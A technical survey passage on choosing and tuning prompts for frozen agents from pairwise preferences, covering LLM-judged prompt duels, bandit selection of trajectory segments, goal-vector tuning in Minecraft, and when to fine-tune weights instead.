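Wu and colleagues replaced the user with a language model. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 wrote the prompts, carried out the tasks and judged the results. On 16 reasoning tasks from the benchmark BIG-bench Hard, the search began with 20 prompts and ran for 30 rounds of 25 duels, 750 in all, with pairs chosen by Double Thompson sampling. The selected prompts were the most accurate on 13 of the 16 tasks. The alternatives were no prompt, two stock phrases that ask for step-by-step reasoning, and a simpler search that drops the loser after each duel.

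In another test, the prompts were instructions for answering web search questions. Averaged over four types of question, double Thompson sampling reached 4.31 on a five-point scale after five rounds, while random pairs needed fifteen. Choosing the pairs carefully therefore cut the number of duels by about two thirds.

The quality of the judge mattered more. When two prompts led to different answers on a task about geometric shapes, Llama picked the correct one only 59% of the time, compared with 89% on a task about tracking seven objects. At 59% accuracy, a majority of five votes is right only 67% of the time, and it takes about 50 votes to reach 90%. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge, accuracy on the shapes task rose to 87%. The study used humans only to check the final scoring. Ten volunteers compared 20 pairs of answers that Llama had scored differently, and on average 87% of the volunteers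 agreed with Llama about which answer was better.

Wu and colleagues also tested how much a fixed pool of prompts limits accuracy. One version kept the original 20 prompts throughout. The other twice replaced the ten worst prompts with new ones that the model wrote based on the best prompt so far. Replacing prompts improved accuracy significantly on 8 of the 16 tasks, by about 6 percentage points on the three with the largest gains, and made no clear difference on the rest.

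*DUEL-EVOLVE* (Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) goes further by producing new candidates in every round, though its candidates are answers to a single problem, not prompts. The same model writes the answers, judges them in pairs and then writes better ones after seeing the strongest so far with their estimated scores. It judges each pair in both orders, and the program ignores the result if the two verdicts differ. On 150 multiple-choice mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 57% to 90% in ten rounds and eventually reached 94%, more than 20 points above the best alternative. On 99 programming problems, a larger model reached 37.4%, but that search also used a few public test cases.

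At twelve new answers per round, each problem has 120 candidates after ten rounds, far more than a person would want to read. Karlekar and colleagues also warn that a model judging its own work amplifies its biases, such as a preference for confident answers over correct ones.

### Choosing pieces of trajectory

Selection also works for agents that read trajectories. *Towards bandit-based prompt-tuning for in-the-wild foundation agents* (Rietz, Smirnov and colleagues, 2025) builds a prompt from several short segments of expert demonstrations and searches for the best combination. One demonstration of 200 time steps contains 196 different five-step segments, so there are 38,416 ways to fill a prompt with two of them, too many to treat each as a separate candidate.

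Their program therefore trains a separate model for each position in the prompt. The model $\phi_j$ predicts the total reward the agent will earn if a given segment is placed in position $j$. The program usually fills each position with the segment that has the highest prediction, but sometimes tries another. It then runs the agent and retrains the models on the result. For two positions, it has to predict $2 \times 196 = 392$ values instead of $196^2 = 38{,}416$.

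This shortcut assumes that the segments contribute independently, which is plausible because the agent saw independently drawn segments in training. In a later, extended version, Rietz and colleagues prove that if interactions between segments change the reward by at most $\varepsilon$, they add at most $2\varepsilon$ per round to the regret. The extended method can also describe each segment by the frozen agent's internal representation, which keeps the prediction models small when the states are large, as with camera images.

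Rietz and colleagues report better results from selecting prompts than from earlier ways of tuning them, including the ranking method of Hu and colleagues. That comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing over adjusting, because the selection program received the total reward of every run while the ranking method used only their order. Selection has the advantage that every segment is a real piece of trajectory, with consistent states and valid actions. But the program can only choose segments from the demonstrations, which in these experiments came from experts at the target task.

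The method doesn't require numerical rewards. The program could use Lin and colleagues' loss to train the models $\phi_j$ on a person's comparisons, and draw segments from the agent's training data instead of from an expert. With 20 answers, it would probably need to use very few features, such as the average speed in each segment.

### Why one sentence can do more than many small steps

For a language agent, a language model that acts through tools or other software, the pool can be a set of written instructions. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes such prompts as a way to set the agent's goals and constraints without further training. A few words can change the task completely, as in Lin and colleagues' sentiment example. The first instruction was "provide negative responses to the given inputs", and accuracy was 0%. The final instruction was to give "the sentiment (positive/negative)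 of the given inputs", and accuracy rose to 90%.

It would be very hard to make the same change by adjusting a soft prompt with comparisons. A soft prompt of ten tokens with 4,096 numbers each, a common size, has 40,960 adjustable numbers. On a straight slope, one comparison of two nearby prompts gives a direction with a downhill fraction of 0.004. The two instructions also describe different tasks, and a prompt halfway between them may describe neither, so there may be no slope to follow.

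Choosing between sentences avoids this because the person has to supply only a small part of the information. Picking one of 21 instructions takes only $\log_2 21 \approx 4.4$ bits. The model that wrote the instructions provides information about which tasks people are likely to want, and the agent learned in training what the words mean. The cheetah's controller was never trained on text, so a sentence would be meaningless to it.

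In *Meta-Prompt Optimization for LLM-Based Sequential Decision Making*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5 Turbo as an agent to solve optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through 20 points, by proposing solutions and receiving their scores. Clarifying the task description by hand consistently improved the results. A program that used numerical scores to choose among reworded descriptions and instructions improved the results further.

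Kong and colleagues also warn that an instruction the program tries late looks better than it is, because an agent that keeps a record of its attempts tends to improve. A person comparing two instructions should therefore start both runs from the same record. That isn't always possible. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies agents that meet each task only once, as when their actions have lasting consequences. Once an agent has sent an email, for example, nobody can rerun the task with another prompt to see which works better.

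### How far written prompts steer

The 16 reasoning tasks show how much prompts can achieve when the search is extensive. The median gain over using no prompt was under 3 percentage points, although a few tasks gained more than 15. Wu and colleagues also repeated the final choice using the correct answers, which shows whether the judge had overlooked a better prompt. The table gives the accuracy on five of the tasks.

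| Task | No prompt | Chosen by the judge | Chosen with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out who is lying | 76.6% | 94.2% | 97.9% |
| Tracking five objects | 69.5% | 79.6% | 84.7% |
| Naming geometric shapes | 43.4% | 59.8% | 71.2% |
| Ordering seven objects by logic | 73.9% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| Finding translation errors | 69.8% | 68.1% | 69.5% |

On the shapes, the pool contained a much better prompt than the one the judge selected, so a better judge would have helped. On the last two tasks, even choosing the prompt with correct answers did no better than using no prompt, and neither did three other search methods that used correct answers. On each of these tasks, one of the stock phrases scored about one point above no prompt and the other scored slightly below, but these differences are well within the spread between runs. For this model, the wording of the instruction seems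 to make almost no difference on these two tasks.

On the mathematics problems, Karlekar and colleagues also ran GEPA, a method that searches for one good instruction for all the problems. Its best prompt scored 67% on the questions used to choose it and lower on new ones. The same model scored 94% when it could write and compare many answers to each problem, though this took far more computation per problem. The model could evidently produce many correct answers that no prompt in GEPA's search brought out reliably.

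These tests score a prompt only on the task for which the program chose it, so they would miss most side effects. For example, the winning instruction for the animal task was to choose the larger animal, followed by the words "wildebeest shark elk pit bull manatee", apparently left over from the worked examples. It still scored 100%, so comparing answers would not have exposed the extra words. A judge's tastes can also enter a prompt, and Wu and colleagues caution that their method may favour a style the judge likes over better performance. With a written prompt, the person can read the winner and delete what doesn't belong. A recording of the cheetah running at the right speed also includes the rest of its gait, and if she compared the clips only for speed, she may not notice a limp until later.

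## Finding out why a prompt falls short, and what to change instead

Suppose the person has used up her queries and the cheetah runs at 1.4 metres per second when she wanted 2. Her rankings may have been unreliable, the search may have missed a good prompt, or there may be no good prompt for this agent. It makes sense to test for these in that order because the first test takes about a minute and the last can take hundreds of labelled runs.

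### Testing the rankings

The program shows her ten earlier pairs of clips again, with left and right swapped, and counts how often she prefers the same run as before. If she is right with probability $p$ each time and her errors are independent, her two answers agree with probability

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \tfrac12\big(1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}\big)$$

If she agrees with herself on seven of the ten pairs, that suggests she is right about 82% of the time, and nine suggests 95%. These figures are rough, since a person who guesses every time will agree with herself on eight or more of the ten pairs about 5% of the time. The test can detect guessing, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish a good ranker from a very good one.

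The repeated clips should look clearly different from each other, because it is normal to rank near-identical ones inconsistently. If she contradicts herself about a slow run and a fast one, she may be undecided about what she wants or may have changed her mind. *RoDiF* (2026) lists flipped labels, disagreement between annotators and shifting criteria among the faults of human feedback on robots. Its fine-tuning method still worked with 30% of the preference labels corrupted, so if the ranker is noisy, it may make sense to change the algorithm before concluding that the agent is at fault.

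Repetition won't reveal a consistent mistake, such as always taking a bouncy gait for a fast one. The developer can check for this by comparing her choices with the speeds the simulator recorded.

### Testing the prompt

If the rankings hold up, the developer next tests a prompt that ought to work. She cuts five time steps from a recording of a run at about 2 metres per second and runs the frozen agent from several starting positions with those steps as its prompt. If the cheetah now runs at 2 metres per second, a good prompt exists and the search failed to find it. She can keep this prompt without retraining the agent. If she has no recording at exactly the right speed, recordings at 1.9 and 2.1 would be nearly as informative.

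A failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may need the same information in another form. In *VLA Grounder*, Shodiev, Kachaev and colleagues (2026) found many such cases among vision-language-action models, which control robots using camera images and a written command. A robot asked to put a "champagne glass" on a plate does better if the command calls it "the tall white glass". The researchers trained a language model to rewrite commands, with task success as the reward, without changing the controllers. On seven tasks that involved placing an object on the board with the right symbol, the average success of the controller OpenVLA rose from 24.4% to 63.9%. Anyone who had tried only the original commands would have blamed the controller for failures caused by the wording. The average for a second controller, $\pi_0$, rose from 18.3% to 40.0%, but it did not improve on the task about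 colours. The researchers also note that better wording can't remove movement errors.

In the last test, the developer collects plenty of recordings or labelled runs and tunes the prompt by gradient descent, to give it the best chance of working. Gradient descent requires access to the network's internals. A second prompt, tuned the same way for a speed the agent can certainly reach, is a useful check. If the second prompt fails too, the tuning procedure is at fault.

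If gradient tuning finds a good prompt, the rankings carried too little information to find it. If gradient tuning fails, the most likely cause is the agent. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) recommends concluding that the model lacks the knowledge when a short series of soft-prompt runs leaves the score near its minimum. The evidence comes from object detection with ten labelled images per subject. On medical images, every way of adapting a general vision-language model, including changing its weights, scored at most 1 out of 100, while a specialist detector reached 35.3 after fine-tuning.

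The same study contains a counterexample. The robot controller $\pi_{0.5}$ has a vision-language network and a separate module that produces the movements. Without tuning, it succeeded in 5.0% of attempts to move an object from a counter to a cabinet. With a soft prompt for the vision-language network, the success rate was 1.7%, and changing the prompt's length, the learning rate or the number of training steps didn't reliably help. By the study's rule, the controller would have lacked the skill. But with a prompt that also placed 16 adjustable vectors at the input of the movement module, the success rate was 23.3%, with the weights still frozen. A failed gradient test therefore rules out only the kinds of prompt the developer tried.

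The developer should also judge these tests by what the agent does. In the detection experiments, one way of initialising the prompt gave the lowest validation loss on all nine datasets but had the best or joint-best accuracy on only two.

Fine-tuning the weights on the same data completes the comparison:

| Demonstration as prompt | Prompt tuned by gradient | Weights tuned on the same data | What this justifies |
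|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Not needed | Keep the prompt, or restart the search from it |
| Fails | Works | Not needed | Keep the tuned prompt, or budget for more labels next time |
| Fails | Fails | Works | Change the weights |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Collect more data or use another agent |

### Tuning a goal with more labels and gradients

*Preference Goal Tuning* shows what preferences can do for a frozen agent when labels are more plentiful and gradients are available. It uses two agents that play the video game Minecraft, GROOT and STEVE-1. GROOT takes its instructions from clips of gameplay and STEVE-1 can take them from text. Either way, the instruction becomes a goal vector $g$, which for GROOT has 512 numbers, while the full network has 86 million. One round of tuning has four steps:

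1. Turn an ordinary prompt into a goal vector, $g_{\text{ref}}$, and let the agent play many times with it.
2. Select the best runs and the worst runs.
3. Pair each good run $\tau^w$ with a randomly chosen bad run $\tau^l$.
4. Adjust $g$, starting from $g_{\text{ref}}$, so that the actions in the good runs become more probable and those in the bad runs less probable.

The fourth step reduces the loss

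$$\mathcal L(g) = -\,\mathbb E\big[\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)\big], \qquad \Delta = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi(a^w_t \mid s^w_t, g)}{\pi(a^w_t \mid s^w_t, g_{\text{ref}})} \;-\; \sum_t \log\frac{\pi(a^l_t \mid s^l_t, g)}{\pi(a^l_t \mid s^l_t, g_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ as before and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preferences count. This is the loss of direct preference optimisation, a standard way of fine-tuning language models, except that only $g$ changes. It follows from the Bradley-Terry model if a run's quality is taken to be the logarithm of how much more probable the new goal makes it. The probability of a whole run also depends on how the game responds to each action, but the response is the same under both goals and cancels out.

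At the start $g = g_{\text{ref}}$, so $\Delta = 0$ and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Suppose a new goal makes every action in the good run 1% more probable and every action in the bad run 1% less probable. Over 200 steps, $\Delta$ grows to about 4, and with $\beta = 0.6$, the value used in Minecraft, the loss falls to 0.09. Small changes in the probability of each action can therefore satisfy a preference about a whole run.

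The bad runs are essential. Tuning the goal to imitate only the good runs lowered GROOT's success at mining obsidian from 42.0% to 18.2%. Tuning it with the preference loss, which also uses the bad runs, raised success from 42.0% to 57.2%.

On most tasks, a program used the game's reward to select 150 good and 150 bad runs (180 of each, according to the list of settings). The study estimates that around a hundred runs are needed when people judge them, and its one task with human judges used 40 good and 40 bad runs. Each further round needs a new set of runs from the improved goal, and performance kept rising for up to three rounds. Three rounds with automatic labels would use at least 900 runs.

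Three hundred good-or-bad labels carry at most 300 bits, less than one for each of the 512 numbers in $g$. They can still be enough because the program can calculate the gradient, which gives the effect of each number on each recorded action. A ranking of nearby prompts doesn't provide this information. With the gradient, the program doesn't have to use labels to find out which directions matter.

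### What the labels bought

The average relative improvement was 72.0% for GROOT and 81.6% for STEVE-1, nominally over 17 tasks. STEVE-1's average covers only 15, because it never succeeded at the other two and a percentage gain on zero is undefined. A few very low starting points inflate both averages. For example, one of GROOT's tasks went from 1.2% to 7.4%, a gain of 517%. The median gain was 34% for GROOT and 30% for STEVE-1. On the 14 tasks that measure GROOT's success rate, tuning added 9.7 percentage points on average.

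| Task | GROOT before | GROOT after | STEVE-1 before | STEVE-1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining obsidian | 42.0% | 57.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Pumpkin task | 48.3% | 57.8% | 1.3% | 6.2% |
| Making a crafting table | 5.4% | 14.6% | 4.0% | 9.6% |
| Hunting | 31.2% | 39.8% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

Small improvements like these can add up over a long task. When a planning program used GROOT to make items from scratch, success on the hardest of five items rose from 37.8% to 64.9%.

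Across six tasks with GROOT, goal tuning also beat full fine-tuning by a reported 13.4% in changed environments, where the agent faced new maps, starting positions or tools. On one of these tasks, fine-tuning doubled the success rate in familiar environments from 31.0% to 62.2%, while goal tuning raised it to 44.6%. In changed environments, the original agent succeeded 20.0% of the time, the fine-tuned agent 21.2%, and the agent with the tuned goal 23.4%. Much of what the fine-tuned network learned was apparently specific to the familiar maps.

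Most of the six differences are small enough to be chance. If each agent ran 500 times, the largest relative difference, 8.2% against 6.0% on obsidian, is about 1.4 standard errors. But all six favour the tuned goal, which has a 1 in 64 probability of happening by chance. An agent can also resist overfitting without a frozen network. LoRA, which adjusted 393,000 parameters, scored higher than the tuned goal on two of the six tasks in changed environments.

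Nearly all of this evidence comes from a program that labelled runs by their reward. In the one test with human judges, the agent had to climb a hill. On TrueSkill, a rating system for games, the tuned goal scored 26.0 and the original 24.8, each with an uncertainty of about 0.9. Under TrueSkill's usual settings, the agent with the tuned goal would win about 58% of comparisons. The result favours the tuned goal but is too uncertain to show that 80 human labels are enough.

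*Preference Goal Tuning* also covers a robot arm controlled by OpenVLA, where it tuned the vectors for the words of the command. The settings list only ten successful and ten failed runs per task. The tuned command did better than a reinforcement learning method that changes the weights and about as well as GRAPE, a preference-based method. Twenty labels is close to the budget of the person with the cheetah, but this method also needs gradients, and its labels came from a record of success or failure instead of her judgement.

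### When no run succeeds

STEVE-1 remained at 0% on two tasks, in both familiar and changed environments. If every run earns zero reward, the choice of "best" and "worst" runs is arbitrary, and any goal vector trained to separate them reflects an irrelevant difference.

A low success rate causes a milder form of the problem. STEVE-1 succeeded at hunting 2.9% of the time, so a batch of 300 runs would contain about nine successes. If the reward is all or nothing, the program has to fill the other 141 places among the good runs with failures. Only 6% of the pairs then compare a success with a failure, which may be why success fell to 1.0%. The drop is probably real, since it is based on 1,000 runs before tuning and 500 after, and success fell in the changed environments too. But having few successes can't be the whole explanation, because success on the pumpkin task started even lower and rose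 nearly fivefold.

A person might judge failed runs better than the game's reward does here, because she can prefer a run in which the agent chased a pig and missed to one in which it stared at a wall. Preferences among failures are useful as long as some failures are visibly closer to success than others. For example, if a cheetah never reaches 2 metres per second, a run at 1.5 is still closer than one at 1.3.

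The study argues that tuning achieves more than careful prompting could. It tuned goal vectors starting from five different prompts for collecting wood, and all five then beat the best prompt that people had chosen. This is good evidence that the tuned vectors are better instructions than any of those prompts, at least for this task. But the agent already collected wood before tuning, and GROOT's average reward on the task rose only from 3.14 to 3.62, so the result isn't evidence of a new skill.

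Goal tuning also made occasional skills more common on the other tasks, but STEVE-1 did not gain the skills it lacked. The study excluded tasks with zero success as too difficult, and it states that the agent must already have at least a marginal ability. Goal tuning can make a rare behaviour reliable enough to be useful, which may look like a new skill to the user, but none of these results shows it producing a behaviour that never occurred under an ordinary prompt.

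### When to change the weights

The clearest case for changing weights is the third row of the diagnostic table, where every prompt fails and fine-tuning on the same data succeeds. Another is an agent that is already fairly good and needs correction in particular situations. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, $\pi_{0.5}$ could open a drawer 30.0% of the time. Ten demonstrations gave these results, alongside those for two tasks it could hardly do:

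| Method | Object to cabinet | Turning on a tap | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 5.0% | 5.0% | 30.0% |
| Soft prompt in both modules | 23.3% | 31.7% | 21.7% |
| LoRA in both modules | 26.7% | 26.7% | 78.3% |

The soft prompt did about as well as LoRA on the two weak tasks but lowered performance on the drawer task. A prompt is a fixed change to the input that affects everything the agent does, so it can replace behavior that already worked with behavior overfitted to ten demonstrations. Stopping the tuning early raised the drawer result to 45.0%, still far below LoRA's. With 60 attempts per figure, the small differences mean little, but the drawer difference is too large to be chance.

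Changing an agent's weights can reduce its general ability. In the detection experiments, the LoRA setting that matched the soft prompt's accuracy lowered the model's score on general questions about images by 35%, and a larger one lowered it by 56%. The soft prompt caused no loss once it was removed. This comparison is slightly unfair to LoRA, because the user can switch it off too. The loss matters most when one agent has to handle the new task and all the old ones without switching.

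Changing weights can also take an agent beyond anything it did before. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, wanted a robot arm to lift a cube higher as it carried it. In each round the arm made 50 attempts, and the preferred ones became training data for a version of the controller that responds to a special marker in its instruction. The controller also trained on all the successful attempts without the marker. It produces a movement by gradually turning random noise into actions, and at each stage the program combined the two directions of change:

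$$v = v_{\text{all}} + w\,(v_{\text{preferred}} - v_{\text{all}})$$

With $w = 1$, the arm would imitate the preferred attempts. Rho and colleagues used $w = 5$, which exaggerates whatever distinguishes the preferred attempts from the rest. The next round contains higher lifts than any before, and the user can mark the highest of those as preferred. After three rounds and 150 labelled attempts, the average height had risen from 10.7 to 19.8 centimetres, and three more rounds added only 0.6 centimetres.

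The experiment needed more than the 150 labels. The arm failed at the task completely until it trained on 100 demonstrations, and the simulated version of the experiment had 467 million trainable weights. On the real robot, success stayed above 90% in most rounds. In simulation, strong steering lowered success by 20% to 30%, and on one task it fell to roughly 30%.

The method also depends on varied demonstrations. Rho and colleagues trained two controllers on demonstrations centred on the same height, one with a wide spread and one with a narrow spread. The controller trained on the wide spread reached about 24 centimetres with more than 85% success, while the other reached about 20 centimetres with roughly 50%. For a cheetah that was trained at speeds up to 3 metres per second but should run at 3.5, this approach looks more promising than further prompt tuning, provided that the cheetah's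 runs differ enough in speed for the person to choose between them.

A method that adjusted only the random noise fed to a frozen controller barely changed its behaviour with the same number of labels. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit for its frozen controllers. Steering produces movements close to those the controller would propose anyway, and it can't give the controller a goal it can't represent.

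### Adding a small model beside the frozen agent

Local steering may be all a task needs. In *PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm had to insert plugs into tight sockets, and a person took over when it was about to fail. Each takeover showed that the person's action was better than the one the robot would have chosen from the same position. A small model learned from these comparisons to score actions, and its gradient then nudged the frozen controller's movements as the controller generated them.

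Average success over four tasks rose from 69% to 90.5%. Fine-tuning the weights on the same takeovers gave 84.5%, which is 12 fewer successes in 200 attempts, a difference that could be chance. The data came from 50 episodes per task, with two to five seconds of human control in each. At 30 actions per second, with overlapping windows of ten actions, this amounts to several thousand comparisons, though nobody had to rank clips. The controller had first trained on 50 complete demonstrations of each task, so the takeovers refined a skill it already had.

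The same approach for language agents has mostly improved how they work with a user. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small outside policy for each user that learns from numerical feedback when the agent should search its memory, call a tool or ask a question. This improved measures of user preference but not task success. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) stores each user's tastes as vectors that influence which remembered preferences the agent retrieves. This reduced the user's effort and the number of sessions that timed out, but task success only matched that of a strong alternative.

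Changing a language model's weights for one user may take less feedback than the robot results suggest. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a model learned from simulated users' replies to its answers. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred its answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time. A larger model learned three preferences in succession, over 1,500 interactions, without catastrophic forgetting. But one of the simulated users wanted only concise, casual answers suitable for beginners. When a user can describe a preference that briefly, putting the description in the prompt is worth trying before changing the weights.
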